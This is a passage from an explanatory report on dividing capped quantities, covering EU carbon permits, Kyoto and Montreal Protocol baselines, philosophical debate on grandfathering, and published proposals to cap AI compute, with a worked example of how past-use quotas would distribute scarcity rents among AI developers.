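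The full Parliament was due to vote later in December, and Euronews' *EU carbon market reform survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) suggests that the result was uncertain. The Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a common text, which they aim to do in the first quarter of 2027.

### What each side wants

Energy-intensive companies argue that energy prices and foreign competition leave them unable to absorb higher carbon costs. In February 2026 they asked the EU to stop lowering the benchmarks and to avoid using the correction factor. They also say free permits leave them money for cleaner equipment. But BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, opposes making the permits depend on such investment. It wants the EU to drop the existing conditions and has warned that new ones would add bureaucracy.

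Member states disagree about the scheme. Dwyer (2026) reports in *Q&A*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, called it an "existential risk" for key industries. Seven others, including Spain and the Netherlands, urged the Commission not to gut it. Austria asked for free permits beyond 2034 and a slower reduction from 2028. Countries that support the scheme do not always want fewer free permits, since Spain also campaigned for softer heat and fuel benchmarks.

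Campaigners say that free permits reward firms for waiting to cut emissions. CAN Europe's *Reaction* (2026), from a network of climate groups, says that six steelmakers investing more than €10 billion in low-emission steel have asked the EU not to push the carbon price down. These steelmakers benefit from a high carbon price because it raises their competitors' costs. But their position shows that delaying the end of free permits would also hurt some industrial firms. A firm that built a clean plant because it expected free permits to end in 2034 earns less from it if its rivals keep theirs until 2038.

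WWF estimates that the Commission's plan would allow 2 billion more tonnes of emissions. The increase would come from changes such as the slower reduction of the cap, not from free allocation itself. Free allocation reduces public revenue. CAN Europe estimates the loss at more than €32 billion for 2024 alone, when governments gave away nearly 500 million permits.

Bruegel would allow free permits beyond the planned end date only in exchange for real investment. It calculates that auctioning the permits for energy-intensive industries could raise over €37 billion in 2030, slightly more than the €34 billion a year that these industries need to invest. Governments could then pay for clean plants directly instead of hoping that firms spend their savings on them. But this calculation assumes a permit price of about €150, and at €80 the same auctions would raise less than €20 billion.

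## How have states divided a capped quantity, and is past use a fair claim?

Countries that agree on a common cap have to divide it among themselves before any of them can hand out permits to firms. No authority above them can impose a formula or hold an auction, and a country that dislikes its share can stay out. The main environmental treaties have started from past use and then made concessions to poorer countries. Most philosophers who have written on the question reject past use as a basis for fair shares, but a few have defended it.

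### Kyoto and the Russian surplus

The Kyoto Protocol set out to bring rich countries' emissions in 2008 to 2012 at least 5% below their 1990 level, as Woerdman (2005), in *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol*, explains. Each country's target was a percentage of its own 1990 emissions, and it received one tradable permit for each tonne the target allowed:

permits for 2008–2012 = 5 × emissions in 1990 × target

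A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92% got 460 million permits. The political philosopher Carl Knight notes in *What is grandfathering?* (2012) that most of these countries had targets of 92%, but Australia got 108% and Iceland 110%. Poor countries had no targets. Past emissions were therefore the starting point, but other considerations changed the result.

Russia and Ukraine had targets of 100% of their 1990 emissions. Their economies had collapsed with the Soviet Union, and when governments agreed the treaty in 1997, Russia's emissions were more than a third below that level. According to the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, Russia held 16.59 billion permits at the end of 2011. Carbon Market Watch (2013) cites an estimate that 5.8 billion of Russia's permits, about a third, were surplus. Ukraine had a surplus of 2.6 billion and Poland 0.8 billion. The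 surplus across all countries was over 13 billion, roughly six times the number of permits in the EU scheme in 2005.

Critics called these permits "hot air". They would have done no harm if Russia had left them unused, but other countries could buy them instead of cutting their own emissions. Supply far exceeded demand, and Climate Action Network's *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?*, a campaign newsletter, reports that the price fell from €13 in 2008 to less than €0.50 in 2012. Countries could also carry unused permits into the next period, which threatened to weaken the new targets.

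The generous target gave Russia a reason to join. The treaty could take effect only after rich countries that had produced 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 ratified it. After the United States, with 36%, withdrew, the others could not reach that threshold without Russia's 17%. The surplus was still a problem in negotiations for a later treaty. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, concluded that the other countries could cancel it against Russia's will, but that Russia might then leave.

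At a conference in Doha in 2012, governments let countries keep their old surplus of emissions permits but stopped them from building up a new one. If a country's target for 2013 to 2020 allowed more than its average emissions in 2008 to 2010, it lost the difference. The rule thus replaced a baseline more than 20 years old with a recent one, but only where the recent one was lower. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan fought this decision, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs*.

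### Montreal's delay for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. It also gave rich countries shares based on past use. The original treaty required each of them to hold its consumption at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required them to stop using CFCs by 1996. The Soviet Union had planned new CFC plants, so the treaty let a country add the output of plants already under construction or contract to its 1986 figure, as long as its consumption stayed within 0.5 kg per person.

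Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person could wait ten years before making the same cuts, and could increase their consumption to that level in the meantime. A country of 100 million people that used 5,000 tonnes could therefore go up to 30,000. The threshold gave poor countries room to grow but not equal shares, since Americans used more than 1 kg each.

After the delay, a developing country's baseline was its average consumption from 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. Governments knew this years ahead, so they had the same reason to raise consumption that European cement plants had in 2012. An extra kilogram in any of those years added a third of a kilogram to the baseline. The country could use its full baseline from mid-1999 until 2005, half of it for the next two years and 15% for three more. The extra kilogram therefore allowed about 2.3 kg of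 later consumption.

But the gain was temporary, because developing countries had to stop using CFCs in 2010, and a large baseline gives no advantage once the cap reaches zero. Rich countries also paid into a fund that covered the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined the treaty only after governments had agreed to create the fund.

### How the EU divides its targets

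Under Kyoto, the EU's 15 member states promised a joint cut of 8% from 1990 levels and then divided it among themselves in 1998. Luxembourg had to cut by 28%, and Germany and Denmark by 21%. Greece could emit 25% more and Portugal 27% more, since they were poorer and expected to grow. Sweden was rich but could still emit 4% more, because it already produced most of its electricity from hydro and nuclear power. Germany's target was easier to meet than it looks, because much of East Germany's industry had closed after reunification.

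Since 2009 the EU has tied national targets more closely to income for emissions outside the permit market, mainly from road transport, buildings and farming. The targets for 2020 ranged from a 20% cut for the richest members to a 20% increase for Bulgaria, compared with 2005. For 2030 they range from a 50% cut to a 10% cut. Past emissions still matter, because each percentage applies to the country's own 2005 level. If two equally rich countries emitted 10 and 5 tonnes per person in 2005 and both must cut by 40%, they are left with 6 and 3 tonnes.

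The member states settled their Kyoto shares in one negotiation under a fixed total, so each country had a reason to object if another asked for too much. But in the permit market's trial period, each government set the total for its own firms. A government that issued too many permits did not have to make up for it with cuts elsewhere in its economy, because Kyoto's limits did not apply until 2008.

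### Four countries and one cap

Suppose four countries together emit 2,000 million tonnes a year and agree on a cap of 1,200 million. Arden and Borea are equally rich, but Arden depends on coal and cars and emits far more. Cassia is a middle-income country, and Doria is poor. The table gives totals in millions of tonnes a year, with tonnes per person in brackets.

| Country | People (millions) | Before the cap | Past use | Halfway | Population |
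|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 50 | 1,000 (20) | 600 (12) | 375 (7.5) | 150 (3) |
| Borea | 50 | 400 (8) | 240 (4.8) | 195 (3.9) | 150 (3) |
| Cassia | 200 | 500 (2.5) | 300 (1.5) | 450 (2.25) | 600 (3) |
| Doria | 100 | 100 (1) | 60 (0.6) | 180 (1.8) | 300 (3) |

If permits are divided by past use, every country gets permits for 40% less than it used to emit, including Doria, whose people emitted only 1 tonne each. Dividing them by population instead gives Arden 85% less than it used to emit and Doria three times as much, and Doria can sell most of its permits.

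The "halfway" column shows the middle of a gradual move from past use to population. The best-known plan of this kind is contraction and convergence, which the campaigner Aubrey Meyer and his Global Commons Institute proposed. The cap contracts, and the shares converge on an equal amount per person by an agreed date. If *w* is the fraction of the period that has passed, a country gets

share = (1 − w) × share of past emissions + w × share of population

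Arden starts with 50% of the emissions and has 12.5% of the people. After 10 years of a 20-year period, it gets 31.25% of the permits, or 375 million.

Large sums depend on how long the transition to equal shares takes. Compared with equal shares from the first day, a 20-year transition gives Arden 4.5 billion more permits in total and Doria 2.4 billion fewer. At €20 a permit, Arden gains €90 billion and Doria loses €48 billion, or €480 per person.

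### Does early use create a right?

In 2009 the philosopher Simon Caney wrote that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering. Knight takes him to mean the strong form, in which only past emissions count. Knight agrees with Caney's main objection, that this form would stop poor countries from developing enough to meet their people's basic needs, as Doria's 0.6 tonnes per person suggests. A country might still accept such a split because rich countries would agree to nothing else, but its acceptance would not make the split fair.

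In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, Luc Bovens (2011) argues that past use can support a fair claim to emission rights. The 17th-century philosopher John Locke held that people could acquire common land by working it, provided they left enough and as good for others and wasted nothing. Once land becomes scarce, nobody may take more, but those who already have some keep it. Bovens applies this to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. On his view, the first steam engines harmed nobody and early industry put this capacity to productive use, so countries acquired a claim to what they used before emissions became harmful.

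Nobody can fence off a piece of the atmosphere as they can land, but Bovens answers that nobody fences off fish either, and governments can give boats catch quotas instead. Another difference from land is that governments noticed the harm long after it began. Bovens compares this to orchard owners who discover they have been taking too much from a shared water source. They would have to cut back, but he doubts that all their neighbours, including those with no orchards, should immediately get equal shares of the water, because investments that people made while there was enough for everyone deserve some respect.

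But Bovens does not conclude that Arden may keep half of the permits forever. He writes that if Americans emitted 100 times as much per person as Indians when emissions were still harmless, fixing that ratio for the future would border on "moral madness". He develops an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which several people own wells and all but one dry up. The last owner may not charge whatever he likes for water if his well survived only by luck. Bovens infers that a property right weakens when it burdens others too much and the owner cannot point to his own good management. A poor country without permits could not industrialise, and the heirs of the first industrialists did little to earn their advantage. He therefore defends "steadily converging but initially unashamedly unequal" rights, and says rich countries should also help pay for the damage from later emissions.

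The argument depends heavily on when emissions became harmful. Bovens admits he does not know when that was, and assumes that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then. If the harm began around 1900, Kyoto's 1990 baseline is poor evidence of anyone's rightful claim, because Britain's share of world emissions was much larger in 1900 and Japan's much smaller.

Knight objects to the starting point of the Lockean argument, because the first users could take from an unclaimed atmosphere and later generations never could. A child born in Doria has nothing left to claim, while a child born in Arden inherits a large share without doing anything to earn it. Meyer and Sanklecha (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, also reject the Lockean argument but defend grandfathering on other grounds.

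### Plans that people have already made

People choose homes, jobs and cars expecting to keep emitting about as much as before. Meyer and Sanklecha (2011), in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, argue that this expectation can be a reasonable prediction even if the emissions are unjustly high. In 2000, people in industrialised countries emitted an average of 11.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide each, compared with 2.1 tonnes in developing countries. Meyer and Sanklecha calculate that equal shares of a safe total would be between 0.6 and 2 tonnes per person by 2050, so industrialised countries would have to cut their emissions per person by 82% to 95%.

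They conclude that expecting to go on emitting at the old level gives nobody a right to do so, but that a government should weigh the harm of disappointing that expectation and introduce the cap with as little disruption as an effective scheme allows. They also exclude wasteful emissions from any such claim. For example, if two bulbs give the same light, nobody has a claim to the one that causes more emissions.

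Meyer and Sanklecha (2014), in *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice*, stress that people suffer significant harm when their legitimate expectations fail. Meyer and Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *Legitimate Expectations*, write that an expectation might justify departing from shares that would otherwise be just if disappointing it would undermine people's ability to plan, infringe their basic rights or cost them an extreme amount. They add that governments should warn people in time to change their plans. Such a warning resembles a control date in a fishery, because someone who buys a boat or builds a coal plant afterwards has a much weaker complaint.

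The philosopher Axel Gosseries argues that rich countries should have known from 1995 on that their emissions were illegitimate, and that those who lose from the change have no claim to compensation for later emissions. Knight replies that individuals bear the costs, and that few of them are responsible for their country's emissions. For example, someone who needs a car to get to work did not choose where the government built railways.

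### Past use as one reason among several

Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, bases the case for past use on the burden of change. Suppose High emits 10 tonnes and Low emits 5, both are equally well off, and together they may emit only 10. Equal shares would make High cut 5 tonnes and Low nothing. Knight suggests giving High 6 tonnes and Low 4, so both make cuts but High makes the larger one. Strict grandfathering would give them about 6.7 and 3.3.

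Knight's argument is that High has to cut more tonnes than Low to reach any given level, not that each tonne is harder for High to cut. High probably has more cheap cuts left. On several theories of justice, having to cut more is still a reason to give High more than Low. A utilitarian wants the smallest total loss of welfare, and an egalitarian does not want High to end up worse off than Low. Stronger reasons can outweigh this one, and nearly always do between rich and poor countries.

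In the four-country example, suppose Cassia keeps its 500 million tonnes and Doria gets 200 million. That leaves 500 million for Arden and Borea, or 5 tonnes per person. Equal shares would cut Arden's emissions by 75% and Borea's by 37.5%. Giving Arden 6 tonnes per person and Borea 4, in the spirit of Knight's proposal, would cut their emissions by 70% and 50%. Arden would then get 300 million permits, half of what past use alone would give it.

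Knight compares Australia and Germany, which had similar incomes in 2009 but emitted 18.2 and 9 tonnes per person. A limit of 6 tonnes per person in both countries would mean cuts of 67% and 33%. Knight prefers limits of 8 and 4 tonnes, with cuts of 56% and 44%. The two options allow different totals, however, because Germany has almost four times as many people. If Australia got 8 tonnes per person and the total stayed the same as under the equal limit, Germany could keep about 5.5. Allowing for the past emissions of a country with a small population takes few permits from other countries, but doing the same for the United States would take far more.

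If Arden can buy permits from Doria, a small allocation makes Arden pay for its emissions but does not force its people to stop driving. Knight points out that this still leaves a high emitter poorer than an otherwise similar low emitter. But with trade, the high emitter's claim is for compensation, which other rich countries could provide in money instead of permits.

Accepting the argument might also reward countries for becoming dependent on emissions. Knight discusses a case from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which a man deliberately acquires an expensive taste and then needs more money than others to be as happy. Most people find it absurd that the others should give him the extra money. Knight answers that most high emitters grew up with their habits or acquired them before they understood climate change. That answer would not apply to a government that built coal plants because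 it expected past emissions to count.

According to E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves*, philosophers overwhelmingly rejected these defences, and newer work deals with the losses from change by asking which expectations are legitimate.

### The case for equal shares, and Caney's objections

Equal shares per person are probably the most popular alternative among environmental philosophers and campaigners (Caney 2012, *Just Emissions*). Dale Jamieson bases them on a general belief in global equality. Steve Vanderheiden argues that the atmosphere lies outside every state's borders, so everyone has an equal claim to it. Defenders of equal shares disagree about how to treat past emissions. Vanderheiden would ignore them, Eric Neumayer would give less to countries that have already emitted more than their share, and Aubrey Meyer would let those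 countries start with more and lose the extra gradually.

Caney is an egalitarian but rejects equal emission rights. People's needs differ, since some live in cold places, depend on medical equipment or have a disability that makes travel harder. Egalitarians also care about everything people have, so if Doria gets fewer permits than Arden but more of other goods, the two may still be equal overall. The same objection applies to Vanderheiden's argument, because the atmosphere is only one of many shared resources, along with fish, seabed minerals, satellite orbits and radio frequencies. An equal share of their combined value does not require an equal share of each.

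This objection also weakens any claim that past emissions alone determine a country's fair share of permits. But a climate treaty cannot redistribute everything, and Gosseries defends equal division of this one good partly on practical grounds. Negotiators can check population figures far more easily than compare how well off people are overall. Equal shares are therefore more convincing as a workable rule than as a principle of justice.

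### How long can past use count?

A right of first use would support a lasting entitlement only if it did not weaken over time. Arden could then pass its 50% share from one generation to the next, and newcomers would have to buy permits from it. Bovens rejects such a right because permanent shares would do too much harm to countries that industrialised late.

The argument from expectations supports a period of adjustment, until people have had fair warning and enough time to change their plans. Knight's argument applies for as long as a history of high emissions makes low emissions harder to live with. Knight acknowledges that this could in theory be forever, but power plants and cars wear out, and their owners can replace them with cleaner ones. The baseline would have to stay fixed, or every new coal plant would renew the claim.

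A country can also keep a high share, as Russia did, for as long as the agreement would fail without its signature. This bargaining power explains many actual shares but does not justify them.

None of these arguments specifies a number of years, and the treaties differ on who gets the extra time. The Montreal Protocol gave ten more years to the countries that had used the least, while under a convergence path, delay benefits the countries that emitted the most.

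## What do existing proposals to cap AI compute say about dividing it?

A government can limit the compute in each training run, the share of its compute that a company spends on research, or the total that all companies use. Only a limit on the total requires the government to decide how to divide compute among companies. Suppose three companies own 1,000,000, 400,000 and 100,000 AI chips. A ban on very large training runs applies to all three alike, and each can do as many smaller runs as its chips allow. A rule that each may use at most 15% of its chips for research gives them 150,000, 60,000 and 15,000. A cap of 225,000 research chips in total could produce the same split, but the government could also give each company 75,000, or give most of them to the highest bidder.

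### A ban on large training runs

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil propose a ban on AI systems that take more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to develop. The cluster of ten thousand chips in the earlier example would pass that limit in about three days. Developers of systems between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to show that they follow safety rules, which could include risk assessments and outside audits. Governments would review the limit at least once a year, because better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous systems with less compute.

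Despite the title, the draft sets no total. A company or state may train any number of systems below the limit, so there are no permits to divide. The ban would still affect some companies more than others, because it covers owning and using large systems as well as building them. A company that already has one would have to give it up. The only article about distribution commits governments to work in good faith towards sharing the benefits of safe AI around the world.

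*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a forum post from June 2026, recommends a hard cap on the compute that AI companies use for research, a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and a limit on each training run to make evasion harder. A tax needs no initial allocation, because companies pay for what they use. But if the tax rate rises with a company's own use, a large company pays more for an extra unit than a small one does, whereas in a permit market both pay the same price.

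### A limit on each company's share

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies move compute away from "capabilities" research, meaning any work that makes AI systems more capable. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%, and expands safety research. In the version on their group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year.

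To check the limit, each company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that advances both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. The company might publish the result every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it.

A uniform percentage gives larger owners larger amounts. In the example of three companies, the largest may use ten times as many chips for research as the smallest, because it owns ten times as many. This resembles grandfathering, except that a company's allowance depends on the chips it owns now, not on how much research it did before. It also works like updating. If the largest company buys another 500,000 chips, it may use 75,000 of them for research, and the total for all three rises from 225,000 to 300,000. The limit therefore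 slows research relative to the growth of compute, but it does not fix the number of chips used for research.

The rule would be hardest on a new company that has no customers. An established company can move its chips from research to serving its existing customers. The newcomer would have to find customers, do more safety research, rent out its chips or leave most of them idle. The proposal also doesn't include permits that a company could sell if it wanted to do less research than the rule allows.

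An earlier post from the same group, *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026), suggested minimum shares instead. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The post argues that a compute limit "would apply to all frontier companies equally", so a government could not use it to punish a company it disliked. That is an advantage over rules that depend on an official's judgement, but the same percentage would still allow larger companies more compute for capabilities research. In the example, 5% would be 50,000 chips for the largest company and 5,000 for the smallest.

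The percentages vary by proposal. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, suggested 80% for customers and 20% for research in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. IFP, an American think tank, would first define which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and encourage companies to move resources to other uses only once that research passed a set threshold.

### Auctioned permits for risky training runs

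Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, proposes that a regulator cap the total compute available for "high-stakes" training runs in each period. The regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes based on their compute and on signs of what the resulting system could do. Developers would need permits for the compute they use in these runs, and they could trade the permits. The regulator would enforce the rules through random audits and rising penalties.

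The number of permits a run needs would also depend on its risk. Suppose a developer plans a run of 40 units. If independent evaluators find strong safeguards and set a multiplier of 0.8, the run needs 32 permits. If they find weak safeguards and set a multiplier of 1.25, it needs 50. At $10 million a permit, strong safeguards would save the developer $180 million, so it has a reason to pay for them.

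The multiplier also makes the total compute allowed depend on more than the number of permits. With 100 permits in circulation, developers can use 125 units of compute if they all have a multiplier of 0.8, but only 80 if they all have 1.25. A regulator that wanted to fix the amount of compute would have to adjust the number of permits whenever the average multiplier changed. Developers would also have as much reason to lobby over their multipliers as European companies had to lobby over their free permits. Lowering a developer's multiplier from 1.25 to 1 would reduce the permits it has to buy by a fifth, which is worth as much as getting that fifth for free.

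Christoph would spend auction revenue on audits, evaluation and safety work in countries that lack the means for them, so poorer countries would share in the permits' value even if none of their companies trained large models. Christoph admits that companies might split a large run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, and that governments might misuse the monitoring system to watch private research.

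### Free permits for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would leave training alone and limit only inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. They think a cap on development would be harsh and would damage research. Their aims are to save energy and to help small companies and universities compete, not to slow AI down. Companies that use more than a set amount of compute would receive free permits for electrical power each year, and could trade them or save them for later. The formula is

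permits = computation × benchmark × assistance factor

The first term is the number of operations a company performs, and the benchmark is a standard amount of power per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1. A regulator could raise it for companies that use clean energy, and lower it for those that burn fossil fuels, have broken the rules or have abused a monopoly.

Suppose the benchmark is 1 permit per unit of computation. A company that performs 100 units gets 100 permits. If its chips need only 0.8 permits per unit, it uses 80 and sells 20. If it then doubles its computation, it gets 200 permits, uses 160 and sells 40. The formula therefore rewards any company that is more efficient than the benchmark for doing more computation, just as China's rule rewards cleaner coal plants for generating more power.

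Bornstein and Bedi nevertheless prove that companies compute less under cap-and-trade. In their model, a company balances the better results it gets from more computation against the cost. Let *a* be the cost of an operation, *b* the price of permission to perform it, and *k* a number that describes how results improve with computation. The company chooses

without a cap: x = (k ÷ a)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>

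with a cap: x = (k ÷ (a + b))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>

The second amount is smaller because *b* is greater than zero. The number of free permits does not appear in that amount, just as the number did not affect how much firms A and B cut. But the proof treats the number as fixed, while the proposed formula makes it depend on computation. If each extra operation immediately earns more permits, a company with an assistance factor of 1 pays only for the power it needs above the benchmark, and earns money if it needs less.

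The table applies this to three companies, with *k* equal to 1. It assumes that running an operation costs as much as the permits for one at the benchmark, and that the permit price stays the same.

| Power needed, compared with the benchmark | Computation without a cap | With a fixed number of free permits | With permits that follow computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less | 100 | 75 | 112 |
| The same | 100 | 71 | 100 |
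| 25% more | 100 | 67 | 89 |

The reward would be weaker if permits followed computation with a delay, and Bornstein and Bedi give the EU's two-year average as an example. Companies would still have a reason to save power, since each permit they do not need is worth its full price. But because the total number of permits grows with total computation, the scheme limits the average power per operation, not the number of operations or the total power.

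It would also help small companies less than Bornstein and Bedi hope. A start-up or university below the size threshold would get no permits, so it would have none to sell. Among participating companies, one that performs ten times as much computation as an equally efficient rival would have ten times as many spare permits.

### Selling permits for new chips and robots

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and five colleagues (July 2026), describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, so that AI far more capable than people arrives only in 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course, called Plan A, but does not predict it. Countries would cap how many robots and how much AI compute they produce. How they would share out these national caps is a separate question. Within each country, permits to build are "sold to the highest bidder and can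 be freely traded" (quoted in Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026). The state would pay out the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend".

The review *Plan A by AI 2040* reports that in the scenario, production could still quadruple each year, but demand would grow so fast that a permit for one robot would cost about $200,000 in 2032, a price the reviewer thinks is too low. The dividend that year would be $45,000.

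Growiec and colleagues show that the plan has the same effect on incomes as a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone. Suppose an AI chip will earn its owner $50,000 over its life and costs $30,000 to make and run, including a normal profit. Companies will bid up to $20,000 for the permit to build it. If the government shares that money out equally, each person's income will be the same as under a $20,000 tax on each chip. A few owners would still hold most of the chips unless the government gave people shares in the capital itself. Growiec and colleagues think companies would find the permit payment harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because they pay it before they build.

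The comparison covers incomes but not the speed of AI development. Under a tax of $20,000, companies can build as many chips as they find profitable, while permits fix the number. The comparison also holds only if the government sells the permits.

A permit to build also differs from a European permit, which a firm can use only once. Companies would need no permits for chips they already owned when the cap began, but this advantage would shrink quickly if production quadrupled every year. If permits rose in price after the sale, the buyer would keep the gain and none of it would go into the dividend.

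Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects that Plan A would create "state-administered scarcity rents". In the comments under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of Plan A's authors answers that cap-and-trade is the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate. This describes trading fairly, since companies would decide who uses the permits. But it does not answer Krier's objection, because selling the permits would still give the state a very large sum to distribute.

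### Which proposals settle the first allocation?

Bornstein and Bedi discuss the initial allocation of permits in the most detail. They reject equal shares because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn many of them away. They prefer benchmarking to grandfathering because they think benchmarking does more to encourage investment in efficient technology. They want the permits to be free because they fear "AI leakage", in which companies move abroad to avoid paying.

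Plan A would sell permits to the highest bidder. Christoph mentions auctions only as a source of revenue, and does not say what share of the permits the regulator would sell or whether existing developers would get any free. The article mentions that Europe issued too many permits at first, but not that it gave nearly all of them away. Dean and Larsen's proposal does not use permits, but the percentage they propose would still determine how much research each company may do.

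| Proposal | What it limits | First allocation | Can companies trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Size of each AI system's training | None needed | No permits |
| Dean and Larsen | Share of a company's compute spent on capabilities research | In proportion to compute owned | No permits |
| Christoph | Total compute for high-stakes training, weighted by risk | Auction, share not stated | Yes |
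| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for inference | Free, by computation and a benchmark | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | New compute and robots | Sale to the highest bidder | Yes |

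## What would happen if firms' compute quotas followed past use?

None of the published plans recommends free, tradable compute quotas based on past use. A government that needed the AI companies' consent might still choose such quotas, as American and European governments did when they capped emissions.

In this example, four invented companies train and develop AI models. Each year, Alder uses 50 units of compute for this work, Birch 30, Cedar 15 and Dogwood 5. One unit is the work done in a year by 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, five of the largest developers together had enough computing power at the end of 2025 for about 61 units a year, counting all uses.

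The government caps the four companies' total at 100 units a year. The companies want to use more, so permits have a price, here assumed to be $1 billion a unit. That adds $1.14 to the cost of running one H100 for an hour. In March 2026 an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), so permits would raise the cost of compute by about half.

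### Three rules for the same 100 units

Under the first rule, each company gets a free quota every year equal to its past use. Under the second, the government auctions all 100 permits.

The third rule starts with free quotas and phases them out. Each year the government sets aside 10 permits as a reserve for new developers and for those that used fewer than 10 units in the baseline year. In the first year, it gives away the other 90 based on past use. It then gives away 18 fewer each year, reaching zero in the sixth, and auctions the permits it no longer gives away. Suppose Dogwood gets half the reserve and newcomers get the rest.

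The table shows who holds the $100 billion of scarcity rent, in billions of dollars a year. The last column shows what Dogwood pays for permits if it grows to 20 units.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Reserve | Government | Dogwood's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free by past use | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | – | 0 | 15 |
| Full auction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 20 |
| Shrinking quotas, year 1 | 45 | 27 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 10.5 |
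| Shrinking quotas, year 4 | 18 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 10 | 54 | 13.2 |
| Shrinking quotas, year 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 15 |

With free quotas, Dogwood pays $15 billion, which is $5 billion less than in an auction, because it gets five permits free. But that money goes to rivals that received $95 billion worth of permits free. In an auction, Dogwood and its rivals would all pay the government. A company with no past use would pay $20 billion for 20 units under either rule.

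Dogwood can grow only if the others shrink. With free quotas, it has to persuade one of three competitors to sell some of its quota, whereas in an auction it only has to outbid them.

### Buying chips before the baseline date

Suppose the government announces the cap early and says that next year's use will be the baseline. Alder doubles its chips and uses 100 units that year, while the other firms' use stays the same. Alder's share of total use rises from one half to two thirds, so its free quota becomes 66.7 units and the others get 20, 10 and 3.3. Alder gains permits worth $16.7 billion a year, and Dogwood now has to pay $16.7 billion instead of $15 billion to reach 20 units.

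At the March 2026 price, renting another 50 units for the baseline year would cost Alder about $103 billion. The extra permits would be worth $100 billion over six years, before discounting. Alder would lose only about $3 billion on that basis if the extra chips produced nothing useful, and would make a profit if they earned back a tenth of their rent. If all four companies doubled their chips, the quotas would return to 50, 30, 15 and 5 and nobody would gain. Each would still have a reason to double, because a company that held back would lose permits to the others.

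With shrinking quotas, Alder's extra permits would be worth only $45 billion over the same six years, and with an auction there would be no extra permits. Basing quotas on average use over three years would also reduce Alder's gain. If Alder doubled its use only in the third year, its share would rise to 57% instead of 67%.

Alder might not find the 5 million H100-equivalents it would need. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

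Companies already buy early when they expect a shortage. SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price of renting an H100 for a year rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers who held capacity refused to give it up, AI companies renewed leases on old chips, and smaller cloud companies bought hardware before prices rose further, which made the shortage worse. They were preparing for higher prices rather than a quota, but it is fairly safe to infer that the same companies would also buy early to get free permits.

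A company could also inflate its baseline by misreporting how it uses compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, for safety research and for serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. These reports would give a regulator the kind of records that European governments lacked in 2005. But while a company under a cap on research wants auditors to count its research as something else, in a baseline year it would want them to count compute used to serve customers as research.

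### How quickly a baseline would go out of date

A baseline year that has already ended would prevent the rush for chips, but compute grows so fast that the baseline would be far below current use. Total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. If the government set the cap at the level of a year-old baseline, companies growing at that rate would have to cut their use by 62% on the first day, or by 85% if the baseline were two years old. By contrast, when the European carbon market opened, permits and emissions were within 4% of each other.

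The growth may be slowing, but not by much. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant.

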